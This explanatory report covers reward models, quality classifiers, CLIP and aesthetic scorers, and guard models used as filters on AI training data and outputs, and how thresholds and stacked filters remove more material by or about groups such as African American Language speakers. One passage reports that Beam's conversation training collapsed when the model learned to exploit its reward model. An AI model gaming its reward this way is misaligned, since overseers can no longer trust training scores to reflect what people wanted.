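# Reward models as filters on training data and AI outputs, and their effects on underrepresented groups

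## What is a reward model, and how does its score become a filter?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of AI output, such as a chatbot's answer, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers of generative AI use reward models to train their systems and to choose among a system's answers. They also use other scoring models, which rate text or images for properties such as educational value, offensiveness or match with a caption. A scoring model becomes a filter when a developer writes a rule that uses its scores to keep some items and drop the rest. Developers use such filters at several stages, from gathering training data to blocking finished outputs. If a model gives lower scores to one group's writing or pictures, the rule will remove more of that group's material, whether or not anybody intended it.

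*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the filtering behind FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages for training language models. The builders started with 15 trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one). They had a large language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 of the pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page got its third point if it suited educational use and introduced concepts from school curricula. The builders then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, used it to score all the pages, rounded each score to a whole number and kept every page with a 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the text.

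Hugging Face, which built the FineWeb-Edu collection, also published the model card for the *FineWeb-Edu classifier*. The card's sample input, "This is a test sentence," scores 0.08, which rounds to 0, so the filter would remove a page containing only that sentence. The filter keeps a page that scores 2.6, which rounds to 3, and removes one that scores 2.4, which rounds to 2, without a person reading either.

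A reward model learns from people's choices between two options. This scorer learned from another model's ratings of single pages, so strictly speaking it is not a reward model.

### Learning from comparisons

To train a reward model for a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and record which one they prefer. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and training adjusts r until the numbers predict the choices as well as possible under this formula:

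P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as a's lead over b grows. Statisticians have used this formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, for paired comparisons since the 1950s.

Suppose answer a has a score of 1.8 and answer b a score of 0.6. The model predicts that a person will choose a about 77% of the time, because sigmoid(1.8 − 0.6) is about 0.77. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked a, the penalty is 0.26. If the person picked b, it is 1.46, and the training step pushes r(b) up and r(a) down more than three times as hard as it would have pushed r(a) up and r(b) down if the person had picked a. Training repeats these small corrections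 over many thousands of pairs to produce the finished scores.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A reward of 1.8 therefore means nothing by itself, and a developer who wants a pass mark has to find one by other means. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all annotators. If 70% of them prefer a and 30% prefer b, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in favour of a. The minority's preference only narrows the gap, so a system that always takes the higher-scoring answer will choose a every time.

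Real reward models fit their training data only loosely. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model's scores with the 160,800 human choices it was trained on. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the text that the human had rejected. Some of this is probably noise in the human choices, because a separate language model also tended to disagree with the humans on the pairs that the reward model persistently got wrong. Training still had a clear effect, as harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text when the other features that the researchers had labelled were held constant. The formula converts that gap to a predicted preference of about 89% for the harmless text.

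Most reward models are language models with an extra layer that outputs one number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this design discriminative and distinguishes it from generative reward models, which write a critique or derive a score from the probabilities they assign to possible next words.

### The other models that give scores

Many of the scores that work as filters have no human comparison behind them.

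| Scoring model | What developers train it on | What its number means | Reward model in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | People's choices between answers or between images | Relative preference; only differences count | Yes |
| Quality classifier | Examples of "good" text set against ordinary web pages, or a language model's ratings | Resemblance to the good examples, or a predicted rating | No |
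| CLIP score | Web images with their captions | How closely a picture and a caption match | No |
| Aesthetic predictor | People's ratings of single pictures | Predicted rating of a picture's looks, whatever its caption | No |
| Toxicity classifier | Comments that annotators marked as abusive or not | Estimated chance that a text is abusive | No |
| Guard model | Prompts and answers labelled under a safety policy | Estimated chance of a violation, or a plain yes or no | No |

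"Quality" is the hardest of these scores to define. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of curating training data, chose a classifier that scores a page by its words. Its "good" examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its other examples were random web pages. The score therefore estimates how likely a page is to have come from the first group. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), the words that raise the score most include "Why", "Answer:" and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviation. The project chose its "good" examples because models trained on the text the classifier selected did best on benchmarks, scoring 3.5 points higher on the main average than with more conventional reference texts such as Wikipedia and books. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes such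 scores as predictions of a document's usefulness for training, which serve as a proxy for benchmark results and do not measure the document's intrinsic quality.

Quality classifiers can also disagree badly with a third party's idea of quality. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that the company chose to be hard, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. The DataComp-LM classifier had an AUC of 0.65 and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good page outscores a randomly chosen bad one, so random scoring would get 0.5. On ordinary web pages, the figures were still only 0.60 and 0.66, respectively, measured against labels from Reflection AI's own judge model.

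The term "reward model" has a looser meaning for images. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are reward models in the strict sense, because their developers trained them on human preferences among generated pictures. PickScore's training data came from anonymous visitors to a web app, who typed a prompt and picked the image they liked better. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also count CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor as reward models, which is common usage in image generation. The aesthetic predictor is itself a simple layer on top of CLIP, and PickScore and HPS are CLIP models further trained on human preferences.

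*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case involving text. The researchers fitted the preference formula to pairs of web documents, using a language model instead of a human as the judge. They used the resulting scorer to filter a corpus of 322 million documents and to reward a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning. A skew in the scores could therefore enter a system through both its training data and its training signal.

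This overlap is why this report covers the whole family of models together. They were trained on different data, but each produces a score that someone acts on, and we can ask of each whether it scores some groups' material lower than it should. Evidence about one type does not carry over to another. If a toxicity classifier flags a dialect too often, that does not prove that a preference model gives the same dialect lower scores.

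### From a score to a decision

A reward model's score becomes a filter when a developer adds a rule for what to remove based on it. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe every selection method as a utility function, which produces the score, plus a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide what to keep. Three mechanisms account for most of the filtering relevant to this report.

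The simplest filter is a fixed threshold, like the 3 in FineWeb-Edu. The threshold can matter as much as the model that produces the scores. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), using the same scores with a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. FineWeb-Edu's developers chose 3 because models trained on that version had the best average benchmark results. Other developers use the same classifier with different thresholds. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small models, uses 2.75 in its first stage and 3.2 in its second. A claim that the classifier removes some share of a group's pages is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

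A developer can instead keep the top k percent. DataComp-LM keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents. It also tested 15% and 20%, and benchmark results fell as the percentage rose. Under this rule, whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the pool. If a developer adds a large batch of high-scoring textbooks, pages near the cut-off drop out even though their own scores haven't changed. Researchers who audit filters also use percentile rules, because these let them compare models that score on different scales. *AboutMe* (2024), an audit based on how website authors describe themselves, applies a strict version that keeps only the top 10% and a lenient one that drops only the bottom 10%.

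Best-of-n selection filters outputs. The system generates n candidates for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls this approach generate-then-rank. In a test of 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used n = 16, so 15 of every 16 answers went unused. Image generators can work the same way. Best-of-n suits reward models because it only needs a ranking of the candidates, not a pass mark. The top candidate is therefore chosen whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 3.

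Scores can also determine how often a model trains on each text that passes a filter. Reflection AI used a quality classifier to cut its English web text from 14.9 to 6.7 trillion tokens, then repeated the higher-scoring parts of what remained up to about twice.

### Whose material, and what counts as unequal

To tell whether a filter removes more of a group's material, we first have to define which material is the group's. Text *by* a group is text that its members wrote on any subject, such as a recipe on a Muslim author's blog, and it may be in a dialect such as African American Language (AAL). Text *about* a group mentions or discusses its members, whoever wrote it. For example, a news report on a mosque is text about Muslims. Pictures *of* a group show people whom viewers take to be its members. Abdel Magid and colleagues refer to perceived gender and race because the people in synthetic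 images aren't real and have no identity to report.

Filters can treat text about a group very differently from text by its members, and so can audits. The bias analysis that accompanies FineWeb covers text *about* groups: it counts words such as "woman", "muslim" and "hindu" and looks at the words that appear near them. It cannot show whether the filter removed more pages written by women or by Muslims, because that requires information about who wrote the pages, as in *AboutMe*.

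The simplest measure of unequal treatment is the pass rate, the share of a group's items that a filter keeps. Suppose a quality filter receives 1,000 pages from each of two groups and keeps 80 from the first and 50 from the second. The pass rates are 8% and 5%, and the pass-rate ratio, the second group's rate divided by the first's, is 0.63. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment on this measure. The gap looks much smaller when removal rates are compared, because the filter removes 92% of the first group's pages and 95% of the second's, a ratio of 1.03. Both ratios are correct, so it is useful to check which one a study reports.

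A filter that makes no mistakes can still pass a smaller share of one group's pages than another's. Suppose 100 of the first group's 1,000 pages meet the filter's standard, and 50 of the second group's 1,000 do. A filter with no errors would pass 10% and 5%, a ratio of 0.5. Differences in topic alone can produce such a gap. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raises the share of pages on education and history and lowers the share on entertainment and travel, so a group that writes mostly about films would lose more of its pages even if every score were accurate. A filter can also make mistakes when pass rates are equal, because it can wrongly reject good pages from one group and pass the same number of bad pages from that group.

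A safety filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. If a filter flags 60 of 1,000 harmless comments and misses 50 of 200 harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 25%. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, so comparing groups fairly requires both.

Quality filters make the corresponding errors. Hugging Face tested its classifier on 46,867 pages that Llama 3 had also rated. The classifier would remove 1,660 (38%) of the 4,339 pages that Llama 3 rated 3 or higher, and keep 834 (2%) of the 42,528 that Llama 3 rated lower. The filter is strict, and nobody notices when it removes a page that meets its own standard.

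However, "error" here means disagreement with Llama 3's labels, and every error rate depends on the labels used to measure it. If those labels are skewed against a group, a filter that reproduces them perfectly will still have an error rate of zero.

A counterfactual test needs no labels. The tester scores items that differ, as nearly as possible, only in a group attribute, and the difference between their scores is the counterfactual score gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this with sets of synthetic images in which the person's apparent race or gender changes while the rest of the scene stays the same. They rescaled the scores so that gaps from different models are comparable. If the rest of the scene really is constant, a consistent gap cannot come from a difference in quality between the groups' pictures, so this test gives the most direct evidence that a model responds to the attribute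 itself. Text is harder to vary this cleanly, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its tone or meaning.

A score gap does no harm until a decision rule is applied to the scores. On FineWeb-Edu's scale, a 0.2-point penalty would remove a page that otherwise scored 2.6 but not one that scored 4. The number of pages a gap removes therefore depends on how many score close to the threshold.

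## At which stages do scoring models filter, and how do small gaps add up?

Scoring models filter data and outputs at five stages. Developers use them to choose pretraining data (the large general collection that a model learns from first), select fine-tuning examples, reward the model's answers during later training, pick one answer out of several, and block answers that break a safety policy. Each stage can filter out a little of a group's material, and the total loss depends on how the stages combine.

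The main example for text is Beam, a language model with downloadable weights, which Reflection AI described in November 2026. For images, the datasets with the best-documented thresholds are several years old, so this section uses newer image generators to illustrate the later stages.

### Choosing text for pretraining

Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages. Deleting exact copies left 97 billion, which small classifiers sorted into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages. The general English part held 100.8 trillion tokens. More than half were in near-copies, and deleting those left 47 trillion. Rules based on simple properties, such as a document's length and its average word length, then removed 68% of the remaining text, and the quality classifier removed more. About 14% of the deduplicated English text passed both filters.

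Reflection AI sorted the pages first because a standard set of rules for filtering web text works badly on technical pages. Those rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in Beam's final data, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The company noticed because it wanted mathematics and code and checked how much of them the rules removed. The same rules could remove just as much text written in a dialect or posted on a community's forum, and a developer who never measured the pass rate for that text would have no reason to notice.

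Token counts show how much text each filter removed, but not whose text it was. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published both the pool of 9.67 billion web documents they chose from and the 3.15 billion they used, so anyone can examine the 6.5 billion they left out. The pool doesn't include the roughly 214 billion documents that earlier rules on length, spam and language had already removed. To recover those, a researcher would have to rerun the filtering on the original web crawl.

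Olmo 3's quality filter ranks a page only against other pages on the same topic. The developers divided the pool into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. A group that writes mostly about films would lose less of its text than under FineWeb-Edu's single scale, because its pages compete with other entertainment pages rather than with textbooks. However, the developers gave far more weight to science and software when choosing how much of each topic to use, so the group would still be at some disadvantage.

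Few developers allow this kind of inspection. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend to publish neither their filtering scripts nor the results. The study also ran seven text filters on samples of the web and counted the sentences about known people that each one removed. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed less than 5% of these sentences for every group in the study, while the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Quality filters can therefore change a group's share of the data much more. If a filter removes only 1% of one group's text and 3% of another's, the ratio of their pass rates is still 0.98.

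### Choosing images for pretraining

An image dataset usually begins as a list of image links and their alternative text, which websites provide mainly for people who cannot see the pictures. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) trace how the builders of the LAION and DataComp dataset families turned such lists into training data. After some initial cleaning, the builders ran CLIP on every pair of image and text. CLIP converts each into a list of numbers, and the builders kept a pair if the similarity between its two lists exceeded a threshold.

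LAION also used its aesthetic predictor to score the English-captioned images in LAION-5B, then released several subsets with different minimum scores (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*).

| Dataset | Scoring model | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | CLIP | Pairs that score above 0.3 |
| LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B | CLIP | Pairs that score above 0.28 |
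| DataComp's CLIP filter | CLIP | The top 30% of 12.8 billion pairs |
| LAION-Aesthetics, loosest subset | Aesthetic predictor | Images that score at least 4.5: about 1.2 billion |
| LAION-Aesthetics, strictest subset | Aesthetic predictor | Images that score at least 6.5: about 625,000 |

The DataComp rule corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a CLIP threshold is hard to interpret unless the developer names the version. On the aesthetic scale, raising the minimum by two points leaves about one image in 1,900. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, and researchers often use the strictest subset to fine-tune other generators.

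DataComp released its unfiltered pool for research, so Hong and colleagues could compare the pairs the filter kept with those it removed. They found that the filter removed data about some groups, including LGBTQ+ people, at higher rates.

Filters for newer image generators also get stricter as training proceeds. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raised the minimum aesthetic score from 3.0 to 4.6 after the first stage. It also added an image-quality filter that kept about 34% of images in one stage and about 20% in the next. A group whose images score lower would lose most in the later stages.

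Stricter filtering doesn't always produce a better model. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter, with limits on brightness, shape and a "natural" score, that kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. The model trained on the filtered data did worse overall, and its score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers dropped the filter. In Reflection AI's smallest experiments on filtering text, models did best on the top three of 20 quality tiers, but in the largest they did best on the top six, and the company kept nine for Beam itself. Developers may therefore have reasons other than fairness to loosen a filter.

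### Selecting examples and rewarding answers

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, many of them written by other models. In a common method called rejection sampling, they generate several answers to each prompt, score them, and train only on those that score well. For tasks involving long documents, Reflection AI generated several answers per task and kept the highest-scoring one only if it met a threshold. Exact-match tests and a judge model with a marking scheme supplied the scores, so this step did not use a reward model in the strict sense.

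Simple rules can matter as much as the scores. Because Beam is mainly for English use, the company removed any example conversation where the model's reasoning or final answer contained non-English text. Read literally, that rule would also remove an English answer that quotes a line of Spanish.

Developers filter prompts as well as answers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a language model that screens prompts for training an image generator. A prompt passes only if it is in fluent English and doesn't depend on knowing an obscure name. A request for a regional festival costume by its local name could fail if the model classifies that name as obscure. Rejected prompts and answers usually stay in the developer's own logs.

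In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For open-ended conversation, Reflection AI used a generative reward model that graded each answer on a five-level scale by comparing it with a fixed reference answer on nine qualities, such as clarity and tone.

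Five annotators judged each pair of answers used to train this reward model. The company averaged the three judgments that agreed most closely and discarded the other two. If the two excluded annotators shared a dialect or background that the other three lacked, the reward model would learn nothing from their preference.

The company also worked out how a small difference in reward changes a model's behaviour over time. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour, and let L be its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Let g be the behaviour's average lead in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations of the scores given to answers to the same prompt. Then, approximately:

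dL/dt = 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. At every training step, a behaviour becomes more common if its g is positive and less common if its g is negative. Because g is measured in standard deviations, a gap of 0.05 points is large if all the answers to a prompt score within 0.1 points of each other. A companion equation predicted how much the reward would rise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. The behaviours in the study were habits such as unnecessary formatting, so applying the equation to a dialect is an extrapolation, although the formula does not depend on what the behaviour is.

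Developers of image models take the same step. *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's report on an image generator for its WeChat app, describes rewards for prompt accuracy, aesthetics, correct lettering and a natural look.

Reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to write certain kinds of answers, so no set of rejected text represents that change. The closest substitute is to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues released the model from each stage of training.

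### Choosing and blocking finished outputs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that best-of-n selection needs no further training and that developers can add it to almost any model. Beam's fine-tuning data are a documented example, since the company kept the best of several answers to each task. The operator of a finished system can do the same for every request, and the user then sees only the chosen answer, with no sign that there were others.

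A guard model may make the final check. One widely available example is Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025. According to NVIDIA, which hosts the model, it reads a user's prompt, the system's answer, or both, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the type of violation. Its 14 categories include hate, sexual content and specialised advice. If it blocks a prompt, the system never writes an answer, so there is no answer to inspect later. If it checks only the answer, the system can still respond safely to a prompt that looks risky. In Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

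On Meta's own test set for checking answers, the model caught 69% of the harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. Speakers of those languages would face fewer mistaken blocks but have less protection from harmful answers.

Researchers can download Llama Guard 4 and test it on texts of their choice, but only a product's operator has records of what the model blocks in that product.

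### Why strict thresholds widen a gap

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the first group's mean is 0 while the second's is −0.3. The distributions overlap so much that a random item from the second group scores higher than a random item from the first 42% of the time. The pass rates depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold.

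| Threshold | First group's pass rate | Second group's pass rate | Pass-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 16% | 9.7% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.36 |

The gap in average scores is the same in every row. The ratio falls because the second group is scarcer relative to the first at higher scores. At a score of x, the second group has e^(−0.3x − 0.045) items for each one in the first group. That is 0.96 at a score of 0 and 0.52 at a score of 2, and each further point multiplies it by 0.74. A lenient filter mostly removes items from the low end. A strict filter also removes the middle, where the groups are nearly equal, and keeps only the high end.

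If the gap is the same and the first group makes up nearly all of the pool, a filter that keeps the top 30%, like DataComp's, would have a ratio of 0.68. The ratio would fall to 0.57 for a filter that keeps the top 10%, like DataComp-LM's, and to 0.33 for one that keeps one item in 1,900, like the step from the loosest to the strictest aesthetic subset. These figures are illustrations, since real scores may not follow a normal curve.

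Repeating the highest-scoring pages has a similar effect. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which a developer drops the bottom 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times. With the gap above, only 2.6% of the second group's pages would be in that top tier, compared with 5% of the first group's. The second group's remaining pages would be repeated less often on average, so the group would lose influence on training even among the pages the filter kept.

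Best-of-n selection has no fixed threshold, but a larger n works like a stricter one. The second group has the top candidate 42% of the time when each group supplies one candidate, about 36% when each supplies eight, and about 32% when each supplies 50. The best of 100 candidates nearly always has a very high score, and relatively few candidates with such scores come from the second group.

Best-of-n can move a system's outputs only so far from what the model would produce unaided. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a measure of the divergence between the two can't exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 1.84 for n = 16. This limit does little to protect a small group, because a minority's share of the outputs can fall sharply while the overall divergence stays low. If a type of answer makes up 10% of the outputs, removing it completely produces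 a divergence of only 0.11 (−log 0.9).

All of this assumes that the two groups' scores are equally spread out. Suppose the second group's mean is still −0.3 but its standard deviation is 1.2. At a threshold of 0 the ratio is 0.80, but at a threshold of 2 it is 1.21, so the second group passes more often. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same pattern with correct and incorrect answers. When scores are normally distributed and those of incorrect answers vary widely, a larger n can make the selected answers worse. The average gap between two groups is therefore not enough to predict how a strict filter will affect them. An audit also has to report how the scores are spread, especially near the top.

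### Several filters in a row

Suppose a group's material makes up 10% of a pool, and three successive filters have pass-rate ratios of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 for that group compared with everyone else. For every 90 units from everyone else that survive, the group has 10 × 0.8 = 8 units after the first filter, 6.4 after the second and 5.76 after the third. Its share falls from 10% to 8.2%, then 6.6%, then 6.0%. The group loses about two-fifths of its share, although no filter has a ratio below 0.8.

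Each ratio in this calculation must cover only the items that survived the previous filter. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a report on an image generator, gives the counts needed to do this. The developers filtered about 23 million images from an English source in three steps. They dropped images whose required text was missing or illegible, then those that matched their prompts poorly, then those with low aesthetic scores. Dividing the number of images that passed each step by the number that reached it gives pass rates of roughly 81%, 74% and 76%. Their product, 46%, is the share the developers kept. The report breaks the counts down by source, so we can't work out the same figures for groups of people.

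Audits usually test a filter on raw data, and multiplying ratios from such audits can give the wrong answer if the filters are correlated. Imagine that each of two filters, tested alone, rejects 20 of a group's 100 pages and none of anyone else's:

- If both reject the same 20 pages, the group keeps 80, and the second filter does no further harm.
- If the second filter's rejections are unrelated to the first's, the group keeps 64, as multiplication predicts.
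- If they reject entirely different pages, the group keeps only 60.

If a developer filters the normally distributed scores at a threshold of 0 and later filters the same scores at a threshold of 2, the final ratio is 0.47, because the second filter alone determines what survives. Multiplying the two ratios from the table would give 0.36, which overstates the gap.

The evidence on how much real filters overlap is incomplete. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the seven filters they studied differed considerably in the content they removed, which suggests that losses from different types of filter add up. Filters from the same developer may be more alike. When Reflection AI selected examples to train its quality classifier, it favoured documents that had received middling or high scores from an earlier classifier. The new classifier was therefore trained on relatively few of the pages that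 the earlier one had scored low, and could repeat some of its mistakes.

The multiplication also applies only to filters that act on the same pool of items. A model trained on the filtered pool produces new text or images, and a group with 6% of the training data won't necessarily appear in 6% of the outputs. Overlap between filters doesn't protect the group at this stage. Applying the same filter to the training data twice removes nothing more the second time, but the same scoring model can penalise the group again when it grades the new outputs.

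### One scoring model in several roles

Image developers often use the same family of reward models to filter datasets, train generators, select finished pictures and evaluate the results, as Abdel Magid and colleagues describe. For example, Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with LAION's aesthetic predictor, and that researchers also use the predictor to rate generated images. One measure of a generator's quality is the percentage of its pictures that score above 6.5, the same cutoff used for the strictest training subset.

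CLIP's influence has spread in a similar way. The builders of LAION used OpenAI's original CLIP to choose image-text pairs, and other developers trained new CLIP models on those pairs. The new models therefore learned what a good match looks like from data the original had selected. Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation described any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope.

Using the same scoring model to filter and to evaluate can hide the harm the filtering does. If a generator shows the first group in 90% of its pictures and the second group in 10%, and their average scores are 0 and −0.3 as above, the overall average is −0.03. If the generator stopped showing the second group, the average would rise to 0, which the evaluation would count as an improvement. Evaluating with a different scoring model would help only if that model didn't have the same skew.

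Developers know about this problem in other contexts. The first version of Beam's conversation training improved for a while and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward model. Reflection AI collected new human judgments every two weeks to catch divergence between the reward model and human raters. When it generated practice tasks with models from one family, it had models from a different family vote on their quality, and only about 42% of the tasks passed. The company also compared its automated evaluation with human ratings. The evaluation predicted that Beam would beat a rival model 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. These averages agree closely, but they could do so even if the evaluation scored one group's language too low and another's too high.

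## Who is removed when text training data are filtered?

Common text filters remove pages in African American Language (AAL) at higher rates than other pages, and language filters remove more English pages from East Asia than from northern Europe. One influential quality filter gives lower scores to student journalism from rural and less educated parts of the United States. Results for women and men depend on the type of filter. The filters behind these findings are word lists, language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, not reward models in the strict sense.

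### A list of banned words

One of the first audits examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a public collection of English web text. Its builders started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a web archive that most language model developers use. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language identifier rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped every page that contained even one word from a public blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", whatever the word meant on that page.

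*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The unblocked version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, so the blocklist removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. The paper also finds that the blocklist disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages that discuss LGBTQ+ identities.

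In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over C4 with and without its blocklist. The classifier labelled 447,032 pages as AAL without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. So 63% of these pages passed the blocklist, compared with 92% of all pages, a ratio of 0.68.

The blocklist also changed which kind of AAL remained. The zero copula, as in "he running", was the grammatical feature the researchers detected most often before filtering, but it was far less common in C4. Because AAL varies with region and class, they suggest that the loss may affect some speakers, such as Southern or working-class speakers, more than others.

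### Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and news

OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier that scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. Their copy distinguished the reference texts from random web pages with 92% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because their articles are all roughly the same kind of writing and can be matched to census data by the school's location.

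The researchers used the 968 schools they could match to the necessary data to estimate how a school's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100%, varied with its surroundings. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. The score would rise by 1 point with a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, a doubling of home values or a quadrupling of the school's size. Each effect is modest, and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

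It is also hard to tell which factor matters, because rural, poorer and Republican-voting areas overlap too much for these data to separate them. When the researchers added each school's racial make-up, they found a positive link with the share of Asian students, no significant link with the share of Black or Hispanic students, and no remaining link with home values. When they instead added the Republican vote share, the rural effect was no longer significant. The data also describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

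Topic and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, compared with articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9 points. A cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.1%, and a report on a Nike advertisement featuring the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 99%.

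These scores agreed little with other measures of good writing. The filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as articles from reliable ones. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended much more on the essay question. Essays about advertising averaged 74%, while essays about group travel averaged 5%. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

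The school study measured articles' scores but not whether they were removed. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of applying a fixed threshold, so a low-scoring article still had some chance of being included. *AboutMe* measured removals directly, on a much wider range of writing. Its researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract each site's topic, its location and the roles its author claimed, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then applied six quality filters and four language filters to one other page from each site.

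The quality filters behaved much like topic filters. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, using the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. All five model-based quality filters tended to give higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations, although the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23.

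The sixth quality filter was a set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, including one that drops pages of fewer than 50 words. It removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Many of the fashion and shopping pages it removed were probably mostly pictures. A text filter can therefore remove the pages of people whose work is visual, regardless of how they write.

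The strict version of the GPT-3 filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to do better, because organisations can afford editors. When they compared sites on the same topic, individuals still did better with nearly all the filters. These results count against the simple explanation that quality filters favour professional writing.

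### English that language filters reject

Developers who want an English model usually run a language identifier before any quality filter. In *AboutMe*, one widely used identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. Topic accounts for some of this, because 29% of the East Asian sites were in a manufacturing and equipment group that scored low. But when the researchers controlled for topic and page length, all four language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any region.

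The study found two causes. The identifiers sometimes mislabelled English that contained foreign names of products, people or places. Other pages were bilingual, such as those with the same text in English and Chinese, and a filter that gives the whole page one label can discard the English along with the Chinese. The study may understate the problem because it left out pages that another identifier had already rated as less than 50% likely to be English.

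Filtering is only one reason a region may have little text in a collection. Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4 contains three pages hosted in Nigeria for every 10,000 hosted in the United States, although Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites may use servers abroad, and the estimate doesn't measure how many Nigerian pages the crawl collected before filtering.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

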